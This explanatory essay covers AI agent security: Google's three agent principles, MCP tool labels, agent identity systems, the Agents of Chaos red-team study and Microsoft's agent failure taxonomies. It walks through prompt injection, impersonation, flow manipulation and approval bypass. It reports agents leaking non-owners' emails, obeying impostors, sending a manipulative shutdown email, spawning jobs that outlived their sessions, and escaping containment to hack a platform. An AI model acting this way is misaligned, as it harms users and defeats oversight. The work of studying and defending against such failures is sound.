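The third principle covers central logging of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and, where feasible, reasoning. Díaz and colleagues add that the logs themselves need protection, because a full record of an email agent's work contains the emails. The reasoning is the least dependable part of the record because the model writes it. If an attacker's text has misled the model, its stated reason for an action may also be wrong, whereas ordinary software records the tool calls.

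They also require a clear description of each action's properties, including whether it only reads or also changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data. Software can use these labels to decide what to block, and reviewers can use them to judge what happened. In the scheme Chuvakin describes, an "action manifest" records what an action affects, what data it uses and what authentication it needs. In his example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, and an injected instruction leads the agent to try to delete every database. The policy engine uses the manifest to identify what the action would do and blocks it.

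This works only if the labels are accurate. MCP's March 2025 specification already let tools carry similar labels. Four yes-or-no labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool reaches outside systems. A missing label defaults to the riskier answer. But whoever runs the server supplies the labels, and a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how an application could use a label it had no reason to trust.

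Under the specification, the labels were hints, and each application decided how far to trust them. This suits a company that runs its own servers and can vouch for them, but most applications trust any server the user has installed. In a March 2026 blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that many servers carried no labels and that no MCP application showed them to users when asking for approval. Approval requests therefore still lacked the transparent interface that Google had called for ten months earlier, although a standard format existed for some of the information it needed.

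A correct label can also make an action seem safer than it is. Fetching a web page counts as reading, but the address can carry private data out, and the page can contain an injected instruction. As the Model Context Protocol post explains, the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what other tools the agent has in the same session. The label for reaching outside systems helps with this more than the distinction between reading and changing, which is Díaz and colleagues' main example. Even so, Willison liked the third principle best. He already found it frustrating when AI systems hid their work, and the paper persuaded him that this was also a security problem, because it makes users less likely to notice that an attacker has taken over.

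### Are the principles obvious?

Adam Shostack, who described Microsoft's threat-modelling procedure in 2008, reviewed the paper in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, published by Shostack + Friends. He read it as a high-level threat model, although Google doesn't call it one. The paper describes a system, what can go wrong and what to do about it. A company building an agent could use it as a template and fill in its own threats. Shostack has urged companies to publish their threat models so that customers can judge whether a product meets their needs and which protections they must add themselves. He welcomed Google's paper as an example.

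For that purpose the paper needs to say who does what, and Shostack thought it left this unclear. Its passage on testing lists simulated attacks, security reviews and rewards for outside researchers. He took most of these to be jobs for Google's customers, yet the paper refers to Google's own reward programme, so a customer might assume that Google is handling them. Two months later CoSAI (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, published three principles very close to Google's, under which agents are human-governed, bounded and transparent. It asked the companies that make the model, build the agent and run the service to agree on their responsibilities before anyone selects a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further on permissions, assigning developers to limit them to the current task, deploying organisations to decide when the agent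 must ask for more, and cloud companies to supply the isolated environments.

Shostack also found the word "alignment" confusing. Google's paper uses it for actions that reasonably match the user's intent, but he quotes definitions from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that refer to human values and the goals of society, or to the developer's intent. He asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy him a ticket. An agent that steered him to a more profitable flight might be doing what Expedia intended, so whether the action was "unintended" under Google's definition of a rogue action would depend on whose intention is meant.

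Shostack's best-known complaint is a joke about the second principle, "Agent powers must have limitations", to which he replied, "Really? Thank you so much!" The joke is fair as a criticism of that sentence. Saltzer and Schroeder had set out least privilege fifty years earlier, and Chuvakin, writing for Google, called such limits "traditional 1980s-style" security. But Shostack immediately added that nobody seemed to have said even this about MCP, whose weak authentication left developers to invent their own. The rule is still worth stating when a widely used protocol has developed without it. GitHub tokens that give access to every repository and a programming agent that could run `ping` with any argument suggest that the rule needed repeating well beyond MCP.

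The joke fits the detailed requirements less well. A developer who accepts them can't let an agent widen its own permissions, leave its tools unlabelled or keep every power active all day, and plenty of products did at least one of these. Some requirements, such as revocable access and a fixed maximum, use existing technology. Others, including permissions that follow a changing conversation and reliable separation of the user's instructions from everyone else's, were unsolved research problems when Google published the paper, which states them just as firmly. Willison's complaint that the wording implies a solution nobody has is therefore more damaging than the charge of obviousness, because a company could adopt all three principles in good faith and believe it had met requirements that no current agent can fully meet.

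## Giving every agent a human controller: identity and authority

Under Google's first principle, every agent has a defined set of people who control it. Its software must reliably tell those people's instructions from everything else the agent reads, and should get a person's explicit consent before any critical or irreversible action. Díaz and colleagues give the examples of deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant payments and changing security settings. A company can easily list an agent's controllers, and ordinary software can pause before a deletion, but current models can't reliably separate instructions from other text in a prompt.

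The principle exists because an agent usually acts for someone and inherits that person's access. If nobody has decided whom it acts for, there is no way to tell whether an action was authorised. Chuvakin (2025), in *AI agent security*, adds that when an agent's job becomes too complex for a person to oversee, the organisation should divide it among several agents. Each agent is then easier to watch, but because the agents have to pass work to one another, it is harder to trace an action back to the person who wanted it.

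### Identities for agents and names for their controllers

Programs have long had their own accounts, and several programs often share one. If three agents share an account, the log can't show which of them deleted a file, and an administrator can't shut out one without shutting out the others. Google's cloud platform now gives each agent a separate identity. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview*, when a developer deploys an agent, the platform assigns it an identifier and a certificate that proves the identifier is genuine. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and the platform renews it automatically. Access tokens for Google's cloud services work only with the certificate, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. If a developer deletes an agent and deploys an identical copy, the copy gets a new identity and none of the old permissions.

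An agent doing a job of its own uses permissions granted to this identity. An agent acting for a particular person also needs that person's authority, which Google Cloud calls a delegated identity. The person signs in and consents, and a separate component stores the resulting OAuth token and lets an administrator revoke it. In one configuration, a gateway adds the person's credentials after the request has left the agent, so the agent never handles them and an injected instruction can't make it reveal them. The log records both the agent and the person.

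According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, the gateway also blocks every connection unless a policy explicitly allows it, and a registry lists approved tools and agents. *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 30 July that the agent identities and the gateway were generally available. Policies that could require human approval for sensitive actions were slower to arrive. *What's new in IAM* (Hemrajani) listed them as "coming soon" when Google presented the system at its 2026 Cloud Next conference.

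Microsoft's equivalent is Entra Agent ID, part of the Entra system that organisations use to manage accounts and access. It is more explicit about who answers for an agent. An agent's owners are the technical staff who configure it and manage its credentials, while its sponsors represent the business. A sponsor decides whether the agent is still needed and, in a security incident, may have to say whether its behaviour was expected. Owners are optional, but nobody can create an agent identity without a sponsor, and a user who doesn't name one usually becomes the sponsor. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that administrators need a quick answer to the question "who is responsible for this agent?" If a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a Microsoft workflow can transfer the role automatically.

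An organization can easily satisfy the rule without any particular person expecting to answer for the agent, which defeats the rule's purpose. A sponsor can be a group, in which case every member has the role, and an agent can have up to 100 sponsors. Sponsors also have little technical power. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports about 460 tests of who could change what, in which sponsors could only add other sponsors. The listed tests don't include disabling an agent, which sponsors can do according to Microsoft's documentation and which is what an accountable person most needs to do quickly.

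Compass Security also found that Entra agents have separate identities but can share credentials. Companies create the agents from a template called a blueprint, and the credentials belong to the blueprint, so someone who steals one may be able to act as every agent made from that blueprint. Google's design avoids this by giving each agent its own certificate.

According to Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, an Entra agent acting for a user sends proof of its own identity together with the user's token, and Entra checks both before issuing a new token for a particular resource. Entra must have issued the user's token for that agent's blueprint, so the agent can't use a token that the user gave to another application.

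### A shared agent and a colleague's files

According to Google's paper, an agent shared by several people needs its own identity and finer permissions than an agent with one user. Its authorisation rules must keep one user from reaching another's data or accidentally causing an action that affects a colleague.

Suppose Ruth, Karim and Jo organise a conference and share an agent that manages their files. Ruth writes, "Clear out the old budget drafts." The agent finds one draft in Ruth's folder, one by Karim in the team's shared folder, and a third, listing each speaker's fee, in Karim's private folder.

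If the agent has its own account with access to everyone's files, it can delete all three. The file service receives a request from an agent that has permission, so Ruth can use the agent to reach a folder she couldn't open herself, much as the Tymshare user did with Hardy's compiler. If the agent instead uses a token that carries Ruth's authority, the file service refuses to delete the private draft because Ruth has no access to it.

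That check doesn't protect Karim's draft in the shared folder, because Ruth is allowed to delete anything there. A policy engine can stop the deletion and ask for confirmation, but Ruth would probably confirm, since she asked for the deletion and believes the draft is out of date. Karim knows it isn't. Google's paper requires a human to confirm but doesn't specify which one when there are several, so the team's developers would have to write a rule that sends the question to the owner of the file at risk.

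The other protections cover different events:

| Event | Check that catches it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier in the team's chat asks for the drafts | The harness compares the sender's account with the list of controllers | The supplier isn't on the list |
| The agent tries to open Karim's private draft for Ruth | The file service checks Ruth's delegated token | Ruth can't open that folder |
| The agent tries to delete Karim's draft in the shared folder | The policy engine asks Karim | Ruth's token is valid for the deletion |
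| The agent tries to send a draft to an unapproved website | The gateway checks its registry | The destination isn't approved, whoever asked |
| Ruth asks what the speakers cost, and the agent has already summarised the private draft for Karim | The harness keeps a separate memory for each user | The answer needs no tool call, so no token comes into play |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. The harness may have saved the summary in memory when Karim asked for it, and if all three users share that memory, the harness can add the summary to Ruth's prompt. Ruth then learns what Karim had kept private, even though the file's permissions are intact and the log shows no improper access.

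### Can agents tell their owner from a stranger?

Many agents run with few of these checks, so the model itself has to judge who may give it instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. The researchers set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, memory, scheduled jobs and tools. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. Each could run any command on its machine and edit its own operating instructions, which named its owner, the person who had set it up.

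For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe sixteen cases, one of them tested after the two weeks. Something went wrong in ten cases. In another, two agents worked out together how to download a research paper, and in the other five the agents largely resisted an attack or request. Shapira's team didn't count all the attempts, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often.

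The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that he urgently needed some emails. Ash gave him a list of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the Social Security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it disclosed all of it, including the number and bank details. Another agent, Doug, declined to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed his private email address in doing so.

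In one case, a researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email and eventually suggested resetting its whole email setup. It asked her to confirm twice before going ahead. The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox but left the email on the provider's server. The owner learned of the reset afterwards and had to set up the mailbox again by hand. Ash had asked for explicit confirmation of a drastic action, as Google's principle recommends, but from someone with no authority to give it.

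On Discord, users can change their display names, but their ID numbers stay the same. A researcher took the name of Ash's owner, Chris, in a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests. Ash noticed that the ID number hadn't changed and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the researcher as Chris. It deleted the files holding its memory and settings, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's ID number in the agent's instructions. It would be safer still for the harness to compare the numbers before the message reaches the model, because the comparison requires no interpretation.

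Other attempts failed. One agent decoded a disguised instruction to spread a false announcement and refused to do so, and it ignored more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. Doug and another agent, Mira, also disbelieved a researcher who emailed them claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. But they checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled. They then rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts could not have convinced them.

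These results are weak evidence about Google's or Microsoft's products, because Shapira and colleagues deliberately gave the agents broad powers and few outside restrictions. Ordinary access control would have prevented several of the failures. For example, if the harness had fetched mail only with the requester's own credentials, the person questioning Ash would not have received other people's correspondence. The study is better evidence about what happens when developers write the owner's name into a prompt and leave the rest to the model.

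### When no user is present

Delegated credentials work best when a person has just asked for something, but many agents start work when an email arrives or at a set time. Microsoft therefore lets an agent act on behalf of a signed-in user, under its own identity, or through a user account created for it, for example because it needs a mailbox. When an agent works without a user, an administrator consents to its permissions in advance, and companies can apply a stricter access policy to agents running this way.

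The controller therefore has to decide in advance how the agent should handle events that nobody has seen yet. If Ruth tells the agent to handle supplier emails overnight, a supplier's message might start it working at three in the morning, but that doesn't make the supplier one of its controllers. A sound design would let the message start only the kinds of work Ruth has already approved, such as filing an invoice, and would hold anything that needs her consent until she is awake. If the agent treated her silence as consent, it could take risky actions while she was asleep and unable to object.

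Someone also has to control when the work ends. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher who owned neither Ash nor another agent, Flux, told each to reply whenever the other posted a message. They exchanged messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and Flux scheduled a job to keep checking for new messages indefinitely. In another test, Ash was asked to put a timestamp in a file and watch whether it went out of date, and it started two programs that would run forever. These jobs continued after the conversations that produced them, without any owner's approval. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a system of agent identities, lists two such behaviors as security threats: acting after authority has expired and spending more than the budget. An expiry date on each credential would limit such jobs even if everyone forgot about them.

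### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose Ruth asks the conference agent to pay a supplier, and it passes the request to a payments agent run by the finance department. The payments agent can verify that the request came from the conference agent, but it can't tell whether Ruth asked for the payment, the conference agent misread her, or an instruction in the supplier's invoice produced the request. If it pays using its own broad access, the payment goes through without a check on Ruth's authority.

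Passing on Ruth's authority restores the check, but giving the payments agent her original token would also give it access to her files. It would be safer to issue a narrower token at each step, covering only this payment up to a stated amount, and to prevent any agent from passing on more authority than it received. Google Cloud promises records that show both the agent and the user when an agent acts for someone. That is enough for one agent, but for a chain of three the log would also need to show who asked whom at each step.

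*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how attackers can exploit such chains by taking over a poorly protected agent, or registering a malicious one, and using it to reach an agent with better protection and more authority. Microsoft calls a related failure inter-agent trust escalation. The survey also cites a demonstration in which a malicious agent used the discovery feature of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, to find agents that had particular tools. Google's gateway would block an unregistered malicious agent but not a registered agent that had been misled, since that agent is on the approved list.

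Communication between agents can also help. In Shapira and colleagues' study, Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests of both agents, and Mira adopted the stricter policy. But Mira could not verify a warning from Doug any better than an instruction from him, and a misled agent would have used the same channel.

### The user, the employer and the vendor

At work, the person talking to an agent often has only partial authority over it, although Google's phrase "controlling user" suggests that this person is in charge. The employee supplies the request and perhaps a delegated token, the employer decides which agents exist and what they can access, and the company that trained the model has already shaped how it responds to the employee and the employer.

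The 2026 identity systems mostly settle conflicts between employee and employer in the employer's favour. Google's platform lets an administrator set an outer limit on what an agent can reach, regardless of its other permissions. In Entra, a sponsor can disable an agent that its users want to keep. Employees can decline to delegate their access, but this protects them only from agents that need that delegation. An agent authorised by an administrator might read an employee's mailbox without their consent and still pass every identity check. This approach is coherent for company data, and employers have always had such powers over office systems, but it means that an agent's "human controller" may be someone the user has never met.

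Neither system accounts for the vendor's influence. Researchers asked Quinn, one of the agents running on Kimi K2.5, about the 20-year prison sentence that a Hong Kong court had given the publisher Jimmy Lai. The answer broke off partway with "An unknown error occurred", as did answers about research into censorship by language models. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to interference by the provider. The pattern makes that plausible, although the error messages contained no explanation and the study doesn't compare how often answers failed on other subjects. Quinn's owner had authorised the question, but no log entry available to him would show that someone else had blocked the answer. Shostack's worry about whose interests an airline-booking agent serves is even harder to investigate, because a slanted recommendation doesn't produce an error message.

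### Who sent the request and what shaped the plan

Authentication happens before and after the model runs. The chat service verifies that a message came from Ruth's account, and the file service later verifies that a request came from the agent acting with Ruth's authority. In between, the model reads Ruth's message together with everything else in the prompt, such as a supplier's invoice. The harness or gateway then attaches Ruth's credential to the resulting tool call, whichever part of the prompt produced it.

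In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash, without impersonating anyone, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document, an online file the researcher could edit, in its memory. The researcher later added "holidays" with instructions for how agents should behave on them. On one of these, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email intended to make it shut down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also gave the link to another agent without being asked. An identity check on the file would have confirmed that Ash was opening the document it had agreed to follow, even though the text had changed.

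Requiring signatures on documents would establish who wrote them, which helps against forged invoices. But a genuine invoice can still contain an instruction for the agent to copy the supplier on all future correspondence. The signature would show that the supplier wrote the instruction, but not that Ruth wanted the agent to follow it.

A log of the whole prompt would show investigators that the invoice was present when the model requested the action, but not that the invoice caused it. They could remove the suspicious line and run the model again, but because its output varies, they would need many runs to estimate the line's influence. This limits what identity can do for accountability. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* lists owners refusing responsibility for an agent's actions as a threat. If Ruth says she never asked the agent to copy the supplier on her correspondence, the log would record the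 conference agent acting on her behalf whether she was telling the truth or evading blame.

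## Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, 2025 and 2026

The taxonomy of AI agent failures that Microsoft published in April 2025 has 27 entries, ranging from attackers secretly adding a false agent to a company's system to users falling in love with the agent they talk to every day. Bryan and colleagues illustrate one entry, "insufficient transparency and accountability", with a case like that of an employee who thinks an AI agent set her annual bonus unfairly. She might sue, and her employer would then have to explain how the agent reached its decision, which it couldn't do if it had kept no record.

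### How Microsoft built the list

Bryan and colleagues call their method a failure mode and effects analysis, a technique engineers have long applied to machinery. Engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and how that failure would affect the rest. To decide what to fix first, they then usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it in time.

Microsoft's team first established what agents look like in practice. It interviewed outside developers and consulted colleagues across the company, including research, security and responsible AI staff and the groups that build agents. Some of the systems responded to a user's request, while others responded to events such as a security alert. Some followed a fixed path, and others chose their own path to a given goal. Several agents might work under a coordinator, make decisions as equals or run on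 separate networks. The team then looked for failures by attacking existing systems and reviewing their code and threat models. It also drew on research into designs still in development.

Bryan and colleagues don't say how many people they interviewed or which systems they attacked, and they don't separate the failures they had seen from those they only expected. When Microsoft announced the taxonomy, it stressed experience, starting with its tests of its own agents, and said it wanted the taxonomy grounded in "concrete and realistic failures". Fourteen months later it described the same list as "largely forward-looking". The later description fits the paper better, because the scenarios read as hypothetical and the paper reports only one experiment, in which a planted email corrupted an assistant's memory.

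The paper also omits the scores. Apart from singling out indirect prompt injection, it rarely compares failures, and it lists a user's romantic attachment beside the theft of company documents without indicating which matters more. One reason to leave scores out is that the same failure could be a nuisance in a meeting scheduler but dangerous in a laboratory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) does rate its failures, by how far the harm could spread, whether anyone could undo it, how independently the agent was acting and how easily someone could spot the problem beforehand. It describes these ratings as illustrative judgements, not validated risk scores. A company that uses Microsoft's list has to score the failures for its own system before it can decide what to fix first.

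### The grid

Besides security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the taxonomy covers safety failures. These affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society, for example when a biased system gives one group worse service. Bryan and colleagues also separate novel failures, which they consider unique to agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more when a system can act.

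| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Harmful content in messages between agents; harms of allocation among users; organisational knowledge loss; putting an objective ahead of users' safety | Agent compromise, injection and impersonation; flow manipulation; provisioning poisoning; jailbreaks that build up across several agents |
| **Existing** | Hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; agents that pose as human users; consent requests too vague to be meaningful; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; insufficient transparency and accountability | Indirect prompt injection (XPIA); memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; human-in-the-loop bypass; function compromise; excessive agency; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation; resource exhaustion; loss of data provenance |

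In an agent compromise, an attacker changes an existing agent's instructions or model. Agent injection adds a new malicious agent, and provisioning poisoning tampers with the process that creates agents. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the prompt emerges from exchanges between agents, so a filter that checks only what users type can miss it.

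Bryan and colleagues expect all six novel security failures in systems with several agents. By Microsoft's account, a single email agent therefore faces none of them, but it is exposed to nearly everything in the box below, including indirect prompt injection. Failures labeled "existing" can still be serious and unsolved. In 2026, Microsoft researchers tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents ran on different models. Microsoft reported that the reliability of an individual agent didn't predict how the network would behave, and that some risks appeared only when agents interacted. These findings support treating multi-agent systems as a separate category, though they don't confirm each of the six failures.

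The boundaries between entries are less clear than the grid suggests. An attacker who adds an impostor has also added a new malicious agent, so the same incident fits both impersonation and injection. The grid includes theft of an agent's memory, but the detailed entry covers only poisoning. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) tests the boundaries between its own 12 failure types by measuring how far different raters agreed. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and reports 0.80 for failures that go undetected and 0.91 for failed interventions or handoffs. Bryan and colleagues report no such test, so two companies using their list might count the same incidents differently.

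### Two attacks and two failures without an attacker

In the paper's example of agent impersonation, agents pass work to another agent named "security_agent". An attacker adds a second agent with the same name. When the workflow next calls security_agent, it sends the task and its data to the impostor. The attacker can then read sensitive material or change the result. Bryan and colleagues expect this to do less damage than compromising an existing agent, but they don't explain why, and an impostor that receives the same tasks could do much the same harm. Separate identities such as Google Cloud's would help only if the workflow checks the identifier instead of the name.

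Agent flow manipulation changes the order in which agents work, or stops them working. In the scenario, an attacker writes a prompt that makes one agent end its output with the word STOP. The software connecting the agents treats that word as a signal that the job is finished and shuts the process down early, so any later agent meant to check the result for errors or leaks never runs. A policy engine that inspects only tool requests wouldn't block this, because no agent has called a forbidden tool. The software treats text as a command, much as a model does in a prompt injection. Unlike prompt injection, though, developers can fix this with ordinary code that withholds the result until every required agent has run.

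Bryan and colleagues treat organisational knowledge loss as a form of overreliance. A company might hand its financial record-keeping to an agent whose supplier later goes out of business. Even if the agent had made no mistakes, the company would then find that nobody on its staff knows how the agent produced the accounts, or how to produce them by hand or in another system. A company that sees this danger may feel unable to leave its supplier, which is a loss even if the supplier survives. Staff relationships can similarly suffer if agents attend meetings on people's behalf. No test before launch would reveal these problems, because they develop as employees gradually forget what they knew. A company could guard against this by having someone do the accounts without the agent from time to time.

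Harms of allocation arise when an agent has to balance the needs of several people without instructions on how to do so. In the paper's scenario, an agent manages calendars for staff around the world without being told whose hours to protect. It favours users in the United States, so colleagues elsewhere get meetings at bad times. The bias may come from the language model. Each meeting might look reasonable on its own, so someone would have to compare many bookings across countries to see the pattern.

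Bryan and colleagues advise developers to avoid prioritising any user, whatever the context. That can't be right for every system, since a hospital's scheduling agent should put urgent patients first, and a meeting between Seattle and Singapore will be inconvenient for someone. They also observe, more usefully, that the problem is likely where developers don't set priorities explicitly. An explicit rule, such as taking turns with the late meetings, can still be unfair, but the people affected can see it and object.

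### Effects, and the place of misalignment

The paper describes eight effects of failures. An agent may pursue a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want (misalignment), or an attacker may use its powers without changing its purpose (action abuse). It may stop working, cause bad decisions or affect things outside its intended environment. Users may suffer physical or psychological harm or lose trust in a system or organisation, and people may lose knowledge or skills.

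The analysis of these effects is less thorough than the method's name suggests. All six novel security entries list the same six effects, so the lists don't help a reader tell one attack from another. The 17 existing entries list no effects. No entry names an impact outside the intended environment, although "insufficient isolation" describes such an impact. For organisational knowledge loss, the failure and its main effect are the same.

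Bryan and colleagues treat misalignment as an effect, whereas researchers on AI alignment usually treat it as a cause, in which a model has acquired the wrong aims and harmful actions follow. They accept that misalignment can arise without an attack, through flaws in data or models, but all six entries that list it as an effect are attacks. The closest entry without an attacker concerns an agent that puts its objective ahead of safety. In one scenario, an agent that must keep adding records to a database deletes all the existing ones when space is running out. The entry lists user harm and loss of trust as effects, but not misalignment.

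An engineer can use the list to check whether each failure mode could happen in her system and how she would detect it. No entry covers a model that has the wrong aims from the start, so she isn't prompted to test for one. Bryan and colleagues could partly defend this omission, because they exclude failures that agents inherit from their models unless working as an agent adds something new. But they include hallucination, arguing that greater autonomy makes it more harmful, and the same reasoning applies to misalignment.

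Microsoft's language has since changed. In October 2026 Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security* quoted Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, as writing that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin. Her reason was that they are easily swayed to get results regardless of an organisation's norms, rather than that they are malicious. Microsoft now calls workplace agents "agentic insiders", a category security engineers usually reserve for disloyal employees. Windows Central relates the warning to an attack in July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The 2025 taxonomy could classify that attack as insufficient isolation, which would direct engineers to the weak containment but not to why the agents attacked.

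### Mitigations

Much of the paper's advice resembles Google's. Bryan and colleagues recommend a unique identity for each agent, and they want ordinary software to control the flow of execution, for instance by ensuring that a security check runs or limiting which tools an agent can use in certain circumstances. Like Díaz and colleagues at Google, they concede that such limits make agents less useful, and they leave developers to find the balance for each system.

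Isolation means restricting an agent to the environment its job requires. The paper counts meetings and physical spaces as environments, as well as computers, so isolation might mean hiding parts of a screen from an agent or putting a barrier around a robot. Developers should also decide which parts of the system can read or write each kind of memory, monitor memory while the agent runs, and let users correct it. To counter indirect injection, the paper recommends trusting outside data less and using techniques that help a model tell data from instructions, though none is reliable yet.

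Interface design and logging are meant to make consent and accountability possible. In the taxonomy's scenario for meaningless consent, an agent asks whether it may send an email but doesn't mention the recipients or the contents. The user agrees, and a sensitive document goes to people who shouldn't have it. A better interface would show the recipients and the contents. Bryan and colleagues are cautious about how much design can help, citing attacks that exploit people's weariness with login prompts and the poor record of cookie banners. They want logs to help users find out what happened, as well as help security teams look for intrusions.

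The paper gives one set of advice for the whole taxonomy, although Microsoft said in its announcement that the taxonomy suggested mitigations for each category of harm. It doesn't match measures to individual failures or test how well any of them work. The advice covers attacks much better than safety failures. Logs might preserve some of the method behind a company's accounts, but the paper doesn't explain how to keep staff able to do the accounts themselves, or what to do about a user who has grown too attached to an agent.

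### The June 2026 revision

Microsoft gave four reasons for a second version of the taxonomy. First, OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues used in their experiment, spread quickly after its launch in January 2026. A security audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it. In the first week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and credentials, and OpenClaw's add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons, some of them password stealers disguised as trading bots. Second, MCP had spread, and researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Third, agents that read a screen and operate a computer as a person would had moved from research into products. Fourth, the AI Red Team had spent a year attacking deployed agents.

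The revision adds seven failures. Most have a close relative in the 2025 list:

| Addition | What goes wrong | Closest 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, MCP server or prompt template from outside contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Function compromise |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal without fully compromising the agent | Agent compromise |
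| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have, and a coordinating agent believes it | Agent impersonation |
| Computer-use visual attack | Content on a screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Indirect prompt injection |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a long session biases the agent's later steps | Memory poisoning |
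| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way these protocols describe and trust tools | Function compromise |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, hidden instructions or the rules for when it asks approval | None |

The 2025 entry on indirect injection covered "any data source" containing instructions, which would include a screen, although Microsoft says visual attacks have no meaningful precedent in the first version. The new entry on visual attacks is still useful to testers, because a filter that reads text may miss an instruction in a picture. Two other additions, supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, overlap. If an outside MCP server supplies a tool description with hidden instructions, the incident belongs under both.

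Capability disclosure is the clearest addition to the taxonomy. An agent that describes its tools and approval rules shows an attacker how the system works, whereas a chatbot that reveals its hidden instructions mostly causes embarrassment. Microsoft's testers relied on such details in many of their most damaging attacks, and often got them just by asking the agent.

The entries on visual attacks and goal hijacking also had earlier support. SecurityBrief UK reported that the AI Red Team, in a secure test environment, had seen deceptive interface elements mislead agents and had seen manipulated task descriptions redirect their reasoning.

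All seven additions involve an attacker, probably because Microsoft drew them from red-team work. A team hired to find ways into a system for a few weeks won't notice that a company is gradually losing the ability to do its own accounting. Observing users for a year might well have led Microsoft to a different list. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) builds its taxonomy from the viewpoint of the user who delegates a task, because that person defines the task, grants the authority and bears the consequences.

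Microsoft also says its year of testing confirmed some predictions and disproved others, but the announcement doesn't identify a disproved prediction or mention any entry that the revision removed. Readers who had built tests around the 2025 list would have learned more from these details than from some of the additions, because they could have stopped testing for failures that don't occur.

### What a year of red teaming found

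Microsoft's testers defeated approval steps more consistently than any other control. Some of their methods targeted the person approving, and others targeted the process that decides when to ask for approval. In several engagements, the testers used outside content to cause a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action beyond starting the agent. The 2025 list had included both the bypass of approval steps and consent requests too vague to be meaningful, so its predictions held up on this point.

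Microsoft (2026) warns in its annual Digital Defense Report, which covers threats to computer systems generally, that attackers already target AI. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, the report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", because the same system that an attacker can manipulate often decides when to ask for review. This problem limits Google's first principle, which requires consent before critical actions. Asking for consent protects the user only if an attacker can't influence when the agent asks or what the request says.

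The revised mitigations address both problems. Fixed rules should decide when to ask a person for approval, so that the model can't skip asking. The software should break a combined action into its parts and summarise each from the underlying tool call, not from the agent's own description. Actions that are hard to reverse or that affect many people should need stronger approval, and an unusual number of requests should raise an alarm. These measures give an attentive person a fair chance of noticing something wrong, but they don't ensure that people read the requests carefully.

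The testers also often found indirect injection and memory poisoning, frequently together. Outside content remained their most reliable way to attack, and one successful injection could plant an instruction that the agent carried into later sessions. Attacks spread over a long session were hard to detect because no single step looked suspicious and most of the tested systems could not examine a session as a whole. Microsoft recommends tracking the source of each piece of text an agent accumulates and limiting how much outside content can build up.

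These findings come from one company's account of its own work. The announcement describes approval bypass as occurring at "very high frequency" but doesn't give the number of engagements, the systems tested, or how many attempts failed. Some of that frequency may reflect the testers' choice of targets, since an approval step is often the last obstacle before serious harm and a red team would attack it in most engagements. The finding is good evidence that skilled attackers can get past approval steps in deployed products, but it doesn't show that approval is the weakest control in a typical agent.

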